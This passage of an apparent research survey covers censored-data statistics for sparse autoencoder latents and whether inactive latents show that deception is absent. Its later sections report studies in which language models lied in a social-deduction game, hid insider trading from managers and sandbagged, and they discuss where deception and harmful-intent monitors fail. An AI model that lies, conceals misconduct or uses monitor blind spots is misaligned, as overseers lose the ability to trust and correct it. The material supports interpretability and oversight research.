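The main obstacle is storage space, because 16,384 pre-activations for each of a million tokens take up about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the activation vectors instead takes about 4 gigabytes if each has 2,048 numbers, and a researcher can compute any pre-activation from them later.

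To compare the mean pre-activation of every latent in the dictionary between groups of texts, it is enough to store each group's average activation vector. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a latent's pre-activation into a fixed shift, which depends on the average activation vector, and a signal that varies with the input. The signal averages zero, so a latent's mean pre-activation on a group of texts equals its pre-activation on the group's average activation vector.

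Statistical methods are useful when only the thresholded values are available, as in an old dataset or the output of a proprietary model. They treat each zero as a value at or below θ and use the active values to estimate the distribution below θ. Most of them need the number of zeros, so if a file contains only the nonzero activations, the researcher has to find out how many tokens the SAE processed.

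### The Tobit model

The economist James Tobin developed the Tobit model in 1958 to study how household spending on durable goods depends on income. Most low-income households spent nothing on such goods in a given year, and ordinary regression gives biased results when many values equal a limit. The model assumes an underlying variable that can fall below the limit by an amount the data don't show. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (Jacobson and Zou, 2023) applies a version of the model to HIV tests, which can't measure the virus below a known concentration. Earlier studies had recorded only whether a patient's level was above a cut-off such as 200 copies per millilitre, which discards most of the information in the measurement.

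For an SAE latent, the underlying variable is the pre-activation. Suppose it is normally distributed over a group of tokens, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The Tobit model asks how probable the stored values are for a given μ and σ. Each token contributes one factor:

- An active token with activation f contributes (1/σ) φ((f − μ)/σ), the height of the normal curve at f.
- A token with a zero contributes Φ((θ − μ)/σ), the probability that the pre-activation is at or below θ.

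Multiplying these factors gives the likelihood:

L(μ, σ) = ∏ over active tokens of (1/σ) φ((fᵢ − μ)/σ) × ∏ over zeros of Φ((θ − μ)/σ)

The estimates are the values of μ and σ that maximize L. To compare two groups, a researcher can replace μ with β₀ + β₁x, where x is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The coefficient β₁ is then the difference between their mean pre-activations.

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of θ = 2 and normally distributed pre-activations with standard deviation σ = 1, and it fires on 15.9% of the tokens in group A and 2.3% of those in group B. The firing rate is Φ((μ − θ)/σ), so the mean pre-activation μ is one standard deviation below the threshold in A and two below in B. The means are therefore 1 and 0, a difference of 1. The average stored activations, 0.40 and 0.05, differ by only 0.35.

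Some tokens affect the estimate much more than others. An activation of 2.5 is 7.4 times as likely when μ is 1 as when μ is 0. A zero is only 1.16 times as likely when μ is 0 as when μ is 1, so it takes about 13 zeros to offset that one activation.

Tobin's limit was 0, and software that assumes the same limit would give badly wrong results for this latent. Group A's active values average 2.53. A normal distribution with mean −4.8 and standard deviation 4.8 has 15.9% of its values above 0, and those values also average 2.53. The software could therefore report a mean near −4.8 instead of 1.

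If a latent never fires in a group, the likelihood keeps rising as μ falls, so the data give only an upper bound on μ. If none of 10,000 independent tokens activates the latent, its firing rate is probably below 0.03%. For θ = 2 and σ = 1, μ is then probably below about −1.4, but it could be −2 or −200.

### Weak everywhere or strong in a few places

The means of 1 and 0 suggest that group A's tokens generally contain somewhat more of the concept. But the same firing rates would arise if the concept were strongly present on 15.9% of A's tokens and 2.3% of B's, and absent from the rest. Suppose the pre-activation averages 5 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The sizes of the active values then differ from those in the first example:

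| Group A | One normal distribution, mean 1 | Strong on a few tokens, absent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Average active value | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Share of active values above 4 | 0.9% | 84% |

A histogram of the active values would also help check the Tobit model. When a latent fires on less than half of the tokens, the model puts its mean below the threshold θ. Its active values should then be most common just above θ and become steadily rarer at higher values, so a peak at 5 contradicts the model.

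A researcher who overlooked the peak could still fit a Tobit model that matches both the firing rates and the average active value of 5. Its means would be −3.7 for group A and −14.1 for group B, a difference of about 10. The true difference is about 1, and where the concept is present, it is equally strong in both groups.

A hurdle model, also called a two-part model, avoids this mistake by estimating two things separately: the probability π that the latent fires, and the distribution of its activation when it does. Here it would correctly report that the groups differ in how often the latent fires and not in how strongly. Bandreddi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data*, prove that the Tobit model is a special case of the hurdle model, in which the same μ and σ determine both parts:

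π = Φ((μ − θ)/σ)

The hurdle model gains its flexibility by making no assumption about values below the limit. It therefore can't estimate the pre-activations behind the zeros.

A zero-inflated model does try to explain the zeros. It assumes that a share p of them are structural, and that the remaining tokens follow an ordinary distribution that can also produce zeros. For a JumpReLU latent, this gives

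P(zero) = p + (1 − p) Φ((θ − μ)/σ)

If p is the share of tokens without the concept, the second term is the share on which the concept is present but the latent does not activate. Interpretability researchers would like to know this second share, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

For example, suppose a concept is present on 30% of tokens, with an average pre-activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on those tokens. With θ = 2, the latent fires on half of them, or 15% of all tokens. A Tobit model with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1.54 gives the same firing rate and the same average active value, without any structural zeros. The two explanations differ mainly in the upper tail. In the first, 4.6% of active values exceed 4, compared with 6.5% in the second. A researcher might be able to distinguish them with 1,000 active tokens, where the expected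 counts are 46 and 65, but with 100 the counts are about 5 and 7. And if the true distribution isn't quite normal, a researcher could choose the wrong explanation even with a large sample.

Sometimes no amount of data can show whether zeros come from one process or two. *A Probabilistic Model for Zero-Inflated Count Tensors with Structured Latent Representations* (2026) shows that every zero-inflated Poisson model, a common choice for counts, has an equivalent hurdle model. Suppose 30% of observations are structural zeros and the rest are Poisson counts with a mean of 1, of which 37% are also zero. The total share of zeros is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.37 = 56%. A hurdle model with 56% zeros predicts exactly the same data without dividing the zeros into two kinds.

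The equivalence doesn't hold in the other direction, because a hurdle model can also describe data with unusually few zeros. *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) makes the same point, but describes hurdle models as accounting only for structural zeros. That description could mislead an SAE researcher into treating every zero in a well-fitting hurdle model as a sign of absence. This would be wrong, because Capponi and Qu (2025) show in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* that when a hurdle model has extra zeros, drawing ordinary counts and then changing some of the positive ones to zero at random can produce the same distribution of data, and in that case the extra zeros all hide positive values.

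### Simulations and the case against Tobit

Bandreddi and colleagues simulated 1,000 people measured five times each and repeated every simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the average estimate of how much the outcome changed over time.

| How the data arose | True effect | Tobit | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process with a detection limit | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| A separate process adds extra zeros | 1.000 | 1.348 | 1.005 |
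| Time changes the size of positive values but not their frequency | 0.400 | 0.288 | 0.404 |

With extra zeros, the Tobit model also estimated the starting level as −1.597 instead of the true −0.200, and its estimate of the random variation was more than twice the true value. As in the example of the strong but rare concept, the model stretches its single distribution far downwards to account for the zeros. The simulation's settings imply that only about 17% to 29% of the values were zero, far fewer than for a typical latent.

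Dropping the zeros did not recover the true effect either. When the data came from a Tobit model with a true effect of 0.400, a regression on only the positive values gave an estimate of 0.313.

Bandreddi and colleagues studied the share of blood cells that carried certain chromosomal alterations, using real data from 1,490 people. A zero could mean that a person had no altered cells or too few to detect. The Tobit model, the hurdle model and a regression without the zeros all gave similar results, including an increase with age. The researchers warn that such agreement isn't typical, and advise against using a Tobit model without also fitting a hurdle model. Researchers can't check from the data whether the Tobit model's assumed distribution is right below the detection limit, because those values aren't observed.

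Wang (2026), in *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes*, objects more generally that Tobit models wrongly treat structural zeros as censored values. In insurance, where Wang works, a customer who had no accident made no claim, so there is no hidden negative claim to estimate.

SAE latents are different, because every token has a pre-activation and the threshold hides it. But the objection still applies to the concept, because an invoice doesn't contain a hidden negative amount of the bridge concept even if the bridge latent's pre-activation on it is −1.1. A Tobit model can at best estimate the mean pre-activation, and a researcher needs further evidence to interpret that mean as the amount of a concept.

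Hurdle models don't always outperform Tobit models. *Type I Tobit Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcome Regression* (2022) kept Tobin's single underlying variable but predicted its mean with a collection of decision trees instead of a linear formula. This model outperformed both the linear Tobit model and simple hurdle models in simulations and on real data. A Tobit model may therefore fit badly because of its linear formula rather than its assumption of a single underlying variable.

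### How chemists handle values below the limit

Environmental chemists have the same problem with pollutants. The most common practice, according to Helsel and Lee in *NADA for R*, is substitution, which replaces every value below the detection limit with a fixed number. Half the limit is a popular choice. Cameron notes in *Benefits of Monte Carlo Imputation of Non-detects in Environmental Data* that this would be the right average if the replaced values were spread evenly between zero and the limit.

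Helsel (2006) warns in *Fabricating data* that substitution can hide real differences and correlations or create false ones. *Methods for Data Below the Reporting Limit*, a chapter of a US Geological Survey textbook, gives an example with two groups of samples whose true means differ. A t-test on the complete data gave a p-value of 0.04, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Censoring all values below 1 hid 70% of one group and 23% of the other. Substituting 0 for the hidden values gave a p-value of 0.01 and substituting 1 gave 0.19, so whether the difference was significant depended on an arbitrary choice of number.

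Substitution does badly in the first latent example too, where the groups' true means were 1 and 0:

| Value substituted for each zero | Mean of group A | Mean of group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 1 (half the threshold) | 1.24 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 2 (the threshold) | 2.08 | 2.01 | 0.07 |

No single substitute value can work for both groups, because the hidden pre-activations average 0.71 in A and −0.06 in B. Substituting half the limit is also less justified here than in chemistry, because a pre-activation, unlike a concentration, can be far below zero.

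According to the chapter, dropping the low values is even worse. If a latent fires on 16% of one group and 2% of another, dropping the zeros compares the top 16% of the first group with the top 2% of the second.

### Kaplan–Meier and regression on order statistics

The Kaplan–Meier method comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, so researchers know only that those patients survived longer than a certain time. Chemists use it in reverse, for concentrations known only to be below a detection limit. Suppose six samples have concentrations of 10, 7, below 6, 4, 3 and below 2. The two limits differ because the instrument became more sensitive between measurements.

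The method works down from the highest detected value. At each detected value, it takes the samples known to be no higher and calculates the fraction that are lower. Multiplying the fractions calculated so far gives the estimated share of all samples below that value.

| Detected value | Samples known to be no higher | Fraction that are lower | Estimated share below this value |
|---|---|---|---|
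| 10 | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 7 | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 22% |

The method leaves the "below 6" sample out of the count at 4, because that sample could be higher or lower than 4. In effect, it divides the sample's one-sixth share equally among the three samples below it. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution or any other shape.

Kaplan–Meier can estimate the distribution of low values only from samples with lower detection limits. A JumpReLU latent has the same threshold on every token, so no values below it are detected. Kaplan–Meier would therefore give only the firing rate and the distribution of the active values, which the researcher already had.

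Regression on order statistics can estimate values below a single limit, but it has to assume a distribution. Suppose a laboratory tests nine samples with a detection limit of 2.8. Four are below it, and the others are 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.7 and 5.6. The method has three steps:

1. Rank the samples and find where each rank would fall in a standard normal distribution. The middle sample of nine gets a score of 0, the highest gets 1.28 and the lowest gets −1.28.
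2. Fit a straight line to the detected values and their scores. Here the line is approximately 3 + 2 × score.
3. Extend the line to the four lowest ranks, which gives 2.5, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4, and combine these with the detected values to calculate averages and other summaries.

Chemists usually apply the method to the logarithms of the concentrations, which are closer to normal. The filled-in numbers are useful only as a group, because researchers can't tell from them which of the four samples had 2.5 and which had 0.4. For the same reason, a researcher couldn't use the method to decide whether a latent that was zero on a particular token came close to activating.

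### A comparison with known values

Antweiler and Taylor (2008), in *Evaluation of Statistical Treatments of Left-Censored Environmental Data*, tested these methods on real samples of water, sediment, plants and fish. They measured the same samples with two instruments, one much more sensitive than the other. The more sensitive instrument measured values that the other had missed, so they could check each method's estimates in 44 data sets.

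In 32 of these data sets, less than 70% of the values were below the limit. Kaplan–Meier estimated the mean to within 5% of the truth in 78% of those 32, substituting half the limit did so in 72%, and regression on order statistics in 63%. Maximum likelihood, the method behind the Tobit model, did so in 44% assuming lognormal concentrations, and in even fewer assuming normal ones. Kaplan–Meier needs data with several different limits, which all 44 data sets had.

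These results make substituting half the detection limit look better than Helsel's warning suggests. But Antweiler and Taylor caution that how well it works depends on how the laboratory reports low values. Some laboratories with a detection limit of 1 report a reading of 0.8 as "below 2" but a reading of 1.4 as 1.4. Substituting half of 2 would then replace every censored value with the full detection limit, which is one of the worst choices.

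In the other 12 data sets, more than 70% of the values were below the limit, and no method gave good estimates of anything except perhaps the standard deviation.

Antweiler and Taylor also tried using the less sensitive instrument's readings below its detection limit, which is analogous to saving the pre-activations. This worked slightly worse than substituting half the limit. Those readings are very noisy and can be negative.

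An SAE's pre-activations have no measurement noise of this kind, because the computer calculates them from the weights. Saving them is clearly the best way to know their values. But interference makes a pre-activation a noisy measure of the concept, and saving it doesn't remove that noise.

*Nondetects, Detection Limits, and the Probability of Detection* (1991) separates the question of which measurements a laboratory reports as undetected from the question of which true concentrations produce such measurements. For a latent, the threshold θ fully determines which pre-activations are recorded as zero. The second question becomes how strongly the concept can be present when the pre-activation is below θ, and fitting a Tobit model doesn't answer it.

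### Zeros in single-cell gene data

Biologists have a similar dispute about gene activity. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in each cell, and most counts are zero. A gene with a count of zero may be switched off, or the sequencing may have missed its few copies, which is called dropout. Estimating the missing counts makes sense if most zeros are random dropouts, but it would remove real differences between cells if many of the genes are off.

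*Doloris* (2025), which predicts how cells respond to genetic or chemical changes, takes the second view. It cites several studies as evidence that dropout isn't purely random and that many zeros carry biological meaning. Its approach resembles a hurdle model. It first uses the relationships between genes to predict which are active in a cell, then predicts the amounts for those genes.

The relationships between latents could help in a similar way. The S latent's zero on "short" looks the same as its zero on "dog", but the latent for "short" is active only on the first. A method that used both latents could detect that the S latent's zero on "short" is unusual. The Tobit model described above uses one latent at a time, so it would treat the two zeros identically.

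### Which assumptions fail for SAEs?

The most obvious problem is the number of zeros. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, so even a latent at that threshold is 90% censored. Antweiler and Taylor found no reliable method above 70% censoring. A larger sample doesn't help if the assumed distribution is wrong. For a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, regression on order statistics would have to predict 99% of the values from a line fitted to the top 1%.

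TopK adds another difficulty because its limit varies by token. It might be 0.5 on one token and 3 on another. A Tobit model can handle this if the researcher knows each token's limit. Eggensperger, Haase and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*, trained neural networks on data in which each censored observation had its own cut-off. Their cut-offs were lower bounds on the true values instead of upper bounds, but the mathematics is the same. On one standard test function with heavy censoring, the prediction error was 62.6 when they treated the cut-offs as true values, 33.6 when they dropped the censored observations, and 28.6 with a Tobit loss. On two of the four functions, dropping the censored observations worked as well as the Tobit loss or slightly better.

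Kaplan–Meier could also use the changing limits, since a pre-activation of 1 is visible on the first token and hidden on the second. But both methods assume that a token's limit is unrelated to the latent's pre-activation, after accounting for any known differences between tokens. In a TopK SAE, the limit depends on the other latents. A text about harbours might produce a moderate pre-activation in the bridge latent and strong ones in the latents for boats, water and cranes. The limit would then be highest on the texts that raise the bridge latent's pre-activation, and both methods would tend to underestimate the bridge latent's pre-activations.

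A Tobit model treats the active values as exact, but shrinkage affects them. If shrinkage lowers every activation of a latent by the same amount, it shifts the estimated means of both groups equally. It would still distort comparisons between latents that have shrunk by different amounts.

The likelihood also treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens often concern the same subject. Suppose there are 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the pre-activations of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.05. For estimating a mean, these 100,000 tokens contain about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the results look far more certain than they are. Bandreddi and colleagues had the same problem with repeated measurements of each person, and gave each person a separate baseline in the model. A researcher could give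 each document a separate baseline in the same way.

Statistical methods for censored data wouldn't undo absorption, because even if one recovered the S latent's pre-activation on "short" exactly, the concept would still look absent.

### An untested application

No published study appears to have fitted a Tobit, hurdle or zero-inflated model to SAE latents. The closest work is the adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues, who read the pre-activations of the lost latents directly. Only the lost latents that had been active earlier in the model's computation showed a simple pattern, which suggests that one distribution may not describe all the zeros.

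The statistical methods would be easy to test on an open SAE. A researcher could hide the pre-activations below the threshold, estimate their mean from the stored activations, and compare the estimate with the true mean. Antweiler and Taylor used the same design, but they needed a second instrument. Repeating the test for thousands of latents would show how accurate the estimates are at different firing rates, and whether they are good enough to use on models whose weights are private.

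## How strongly does an inactive latent show that a concept is absent?

To judge how likely it is that a model's answer was deceptive when a deception latent is zero, a researcher needs to know how often the latent fires on deceptive answers (its recall), how often it stays inactive on honest ones (its specificity), and how common deception is in that setting. Knowing the exact pre-activation behind the zero, whether from the SAE or from a Tobit model, would not be enough.

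### What one zero is worth

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 10% of answers are deceptive, the odds that a given answer is deceptive are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Finding the latent inactive changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − recall) / specificity

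The likelihood ratio is the share of deceptive answers on which the latent is inactive, divided by the same share for honest answers. With a recall of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.999, the odds of deception fall by half, from 1:9 to 1:18, which is a probability of 5.3%. With a recall of 0.95, the probability is 0.55%.

The table gives the probability of deception after one zero, for a specificity of 0.999 and three starting probabilities.

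| Recall | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The probability is low almost entirely because of the assumption that only 1% of answers were deceptive. Observing a zero activation lowered it only slightly, from 1% to 0.80%.

A latent that misses half of all deception can still give strong evidence of deception when it fires, even though its zeros are weak evidence of honesty. An activation multiplies the odds of deception by recall / (1 − specificity). With a recall of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.999, that factor is 0.5/0.001 = 500, which raises a 10% probability to 98%. Specificity has much less effect on how strong a zero is as evidence: raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 would lower the probability of deception after a zero only from 5.8%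 to 5.3%.

Researchers often don't know a latent's recall. Of the interpretable latents that Tian and colleagues tested, 6% had a recall of 0.5 or less. Suppose a researcher assumes a 94% chance that a latent's recall is 0.95 and a 6% chance that it is 0.3. The probability of a miss is then 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.089, and almost half of this comes from the 6% chance of low recall. After a zero activation, the probability of deception would be 1.0%, compared with 0.55% if the recall were known to be 0.95.

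Recall and specificity must also be measured on the same unit of text. A per-token specificity of 0.999 can't be used in the formula with a recall measured on whole answers, because a long answer contains hundreds of tokens on which the latent could fire falsely.

### No activations on 300 inputs

A researcher may instead want to know how common a concept is across many inputs. Suppose a latent is inactive in all of 300 independent conversations. If its true firing rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 1% and lower at higher rates. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the firing rate is at most 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n independent inputs without an activation is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

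Doctors use the rule for side effects that haven't yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using it for samples larger than 30 and asking how thorough the detection methods were.

A latent's recall is the share of conversations containing the concept in which the latent fires. If the concept occurs in a share q of all conversations, the latent fires in at least q × recall of all conversations. So if the latent fires in at most 1% of conversations and its recall is 0.5, q is at most 1%/0.5 = 2%. If its recall is 0.2, the limit is 5%.

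The same reasoning applies to measuring recall. If a latent fires on all ten known examples of a concept, it could still miss up to 26% of cases at 95% confidence, because a latent with that miss rate would fire on all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that it misses no more than 5% takes about 60 examples without a miss.

The 1% is an upper limit on the firing rate, not the best estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits in further calculations can be counterproductive, and that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations. If a researcher starts by treating every firing rate as equally likely, the expected rate after 300 zeros is 0.33%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, it is 0.17%. Over a million conversations,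 these estimates predict about 3,300 and 1,700 activations, while the upper limit would give 10,000.

Sometimes a researcher can run the latent on every conversation in a fixed set, such as one month's logs. They then know exactly how often the latent fires in that set, but still not how often the concept occurs. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report none, burglary is probably rare, provided the residents are telling the truth.

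### Repeated tokens and similar latents

The rule of three assumes independent trials with a constant probability (O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook). Three hundred tokens from three conversations may be closer to three independent trials than to 300. With three trials, the upper limit on the share of conversations in which the latent fires is 63%.

Repeated zeros on a single answer have the same problem. Suppose a latent has a recall of 0.5 because it always fires on invented facts and never on misleading omissions, and these two kinds of deception are equally common. A hundred zeros on one answer would leave the probability of deception at 5.3%, the same as after one zero, because the answer could still contain an omission. If the latent's misses were independent, ten zeros would lower the probability to 0.01%. Absorption is closer to the first case, since a latent that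 misses "short" once will probably miss it again.

Similar latents can also duplicate each other's evidence. If two latents each have a recall of 0.5, the share of deceptive answers on which both are inactive could be:

- 50%, if they fire on the same answers
- 25%, if their misses are independent
- 0%, if each fires on exactly the answers that the other misses

When a latent is inactive, checking a near-copy of it adds little evidence that the concept is absent. Checking separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" adds more, because each covers cases the other misses. To find out which case applies, a researcher can use labelled examples of the concept to measure the group's recall, which is the share of examples on which at least one of the latents fires.

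### The deception latents in a lying game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception fire when a model lies. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. Each model read a transcript of five rounds in which it was the hidden Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. The other players then asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

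The researchers searched Gemma Scope for latents whose labels contained words such as "deception" and "falsehood". They found latents with labels about betrayal and deception (14971), manipulation and deception (6442), false political statements (1741) and misinformation in the news (10248). These four were inactive on most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hid insider trading from its managers. Only latent 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

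In this experiment, the researchers already knew that the models were lying, so the zeros measure how well the latents detect lies. Suppose one latent fired on only one lie in ten and never on honest answers. If an auditor later found it at zero on an answer that might be a lie, the probability of deception would fall only from 10% to 9.1%.

The study doesn't show why the latents were inactive. There are at least four possible explanations:

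- The labels are wrong. Latent 14971 might respond to stories about betrayal and have nothing to do with whether the model itself is lying.
- The latents have low recall. They might detect some of the model's lies but miss those told in games, perhaps because a more specific latent has absorbed the general one.
- The pre-activations were positive but below the thresholds. The paper doesn't report them.
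- The model has no general representation of deception. It might treat "I am a Liberal" as a move in a game. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once.

Latent 5665 may not be a lie detector either. The game gives every player a secret role, so a latent for secrecy could fire whether the model lies or answers honestly. Comparing lies with honest answers in the same game would help settle this, and DeLeeuw and colleagues say future work should include more control conditions.

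The rules could also serve as a control, because the full version mentions deception several times. If latent 14971 was inactive on those passages, it would be a poor detector of text about deception, let alone of deception itself. But the researchers don't report activations on the rules separately, and they shortened the game to run it alongside Gemma.

They also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception and similar topics. Turning down the deception latents generally didn't stop the model from lying, although the same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas. The deception latents may already have been inactive, as in Gemma, leaving little to turn down, which weakens this evidence. Suppressing three latents at once did occasionally prevent lying, but it made the model much less coherent. Strongly activating a latent for "people falling for deception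 or trickery" caused lies on prompts that otherwise produced none.

Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary. They don't say how many lies each latent missed. An appendix describes latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", but doesn't make clear whether this refers to the keyword search or to the latents' activations.

### What separated the trading responses?

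In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a 70B Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal. They compared the average activations for trades and refusals. In plots of the SAE activations, the two groups were clearly separated.

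This suggests that a set of latents can contain information that no single labelled latent provides. But the experiment compared trading with refusing, and a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it. The latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", so they may have detected only that one group of responses contained trades.

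The researchers also used the same responses to select these latents and to show that they separate the two groups. With 65,000 latents to choose from, some will differ between two small groups by chance. A classifier tested on new examples would have been better evidence.

### Detecting deception with all the latents

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained such classifiers on Gemma 2 27B. Some used its dense activation vectors, while others used the activations of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents. The 1,000 training examples covered invented facts, omissions and exaggerations, and the test data contained four other kinds of lie.

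The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first two columns of results are for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The last two are for classifiers trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| What the model lied about | Dense | SAE | Dense, trained on same set | SAE, trained on same set |
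|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Multiple-choice answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE latents did about as well as the dense activations in most settings, but on three of the four test sets that was no better than chance. On the fourth, the classifiers did worse than chance because they tended to score lies lower than honest answers, so a low score would have been evidence of a lie.

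The classifiers trained on the same kind of lie did much better on three of the sets and somewhat better on the fourth. They also had the advantage of using activations from after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. Still, their results show that the model's activations could contain information about a lie that a classifier trained on other lies missed.

These results are also relevant to the lying game. If SAE latents together carry about as much information about deception as dense activations do, the inactive latents in Gemma may have been the wrong ones to look at. The comparison is only partial, because Moustafa and colleagues used a different Gemma model and different lies. They also tested the SAE at only one layer and didn't calculate statistical significance.

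### Dense probes on other concepts

For other concepts, dense probes usually do at least as well as SAE latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. They chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

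They had expected SAEs to help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no improvement on average in any of these cases. SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

These SAE probes used up to 128 latents, so an audit that relies on one latent is likely to do worse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A dense probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on new datasets with jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

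The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the dense probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. If someone had picked the best latent for harmful intent and found it inactive, the request could easily still have been harmful.

Smith and colleagues suggest this may be because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or because the SAE learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAEs did help improve the dense probe, however. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a question-mark latent separated harmful from harmless requests so well.

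### Checks on the latent

A researcher who finds a latent inactive should first run a positive control by testing the latent on inputs known to contain the concept. If it is inactive on those too, its zeros are almost no evidence that the concept is absent. If it fires on most of them, the researcher can rule out a dead latent, a badly wrong label, and low recall on inputs of that kind.

The control inputs should come from the same distribution as the inputs in question. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a dense probe on deceptive role-play. Its AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore carried information about sandbagging, but the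 first probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer. Using role-play as the positive control for a sandbagging audit would have made that probe look more reliable than it was.

The control also needs inputs without the concept, to measure specificity. Tian and colleagues used both kinds of input to check their human raters. The raters judged 96% of the texts that had activated a latent to be closely related to its other examples or indistinguishable from them. They judged all the texts written for unrelated latents to be weakly related or unrelated.

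Next, the researcher can compare the pre-activation with θ. If θ is 5 and the pre-activation is 4.9, the latent narrowly missed firing. If control inputs without the concept usually give about 1, then 4.9 suggests that the concept may be present, but if they often give 4.9, it may be ordinary interference. A pre-activation far below θ rules out a near miss but not absorption, which can lower the pre-activation itself.

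The researcher can next look at which related latents fired on the control inputs that the main latent missed, and check whether their decoder directions partly match the main latent's. If those latents are also inactive on the input in question, splitting and absorption are less likely.

The researcher should use one half of the control inputs to choose the latents for detecting a concept and the other half to measure their combined recall, because a latent can match the concept by chance. A latent that fires at random on half of all inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all of five deceptive answers and none of five honest ones. Among 65,536 such latents, about 64 would do so.

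### Checks on the model's activations

The concept may still be in the activation vector even if all the related latents are inactive. A researcher with enough labelled examples can train a dense probe to detect it. If the probe detects the concept on an input where the latents are inactive, the SAE has probably missed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that if the probe doesn't detect the concept, the information may be absent or the probe may not be expressive enough.

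A dense probe also needs its own recall measurement, even if its AUROC is high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With its threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the same recall and false alarm rates applied to whole runs, a negative result would lower a 10% probability of falsification to about 4.7% at the first threshold and 8.3% at the second.

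Probes can also err in the other direction, by finding a concept that the model doesn't represent in any useful sense. A probe may learn from its training data which words tend to have which label, and then recognise the words. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word a random label and trains a second probe to predict it. The random labels are unrelated to anything the model has learned about language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between the probes' accuracy on the real task and on the random one. If they score 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one, the high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

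The next check is whether the missing information is in the reconstruction error. A linear probe with weights w makes this easy to calculate, because its score on the activation vector is the sum of two parts:

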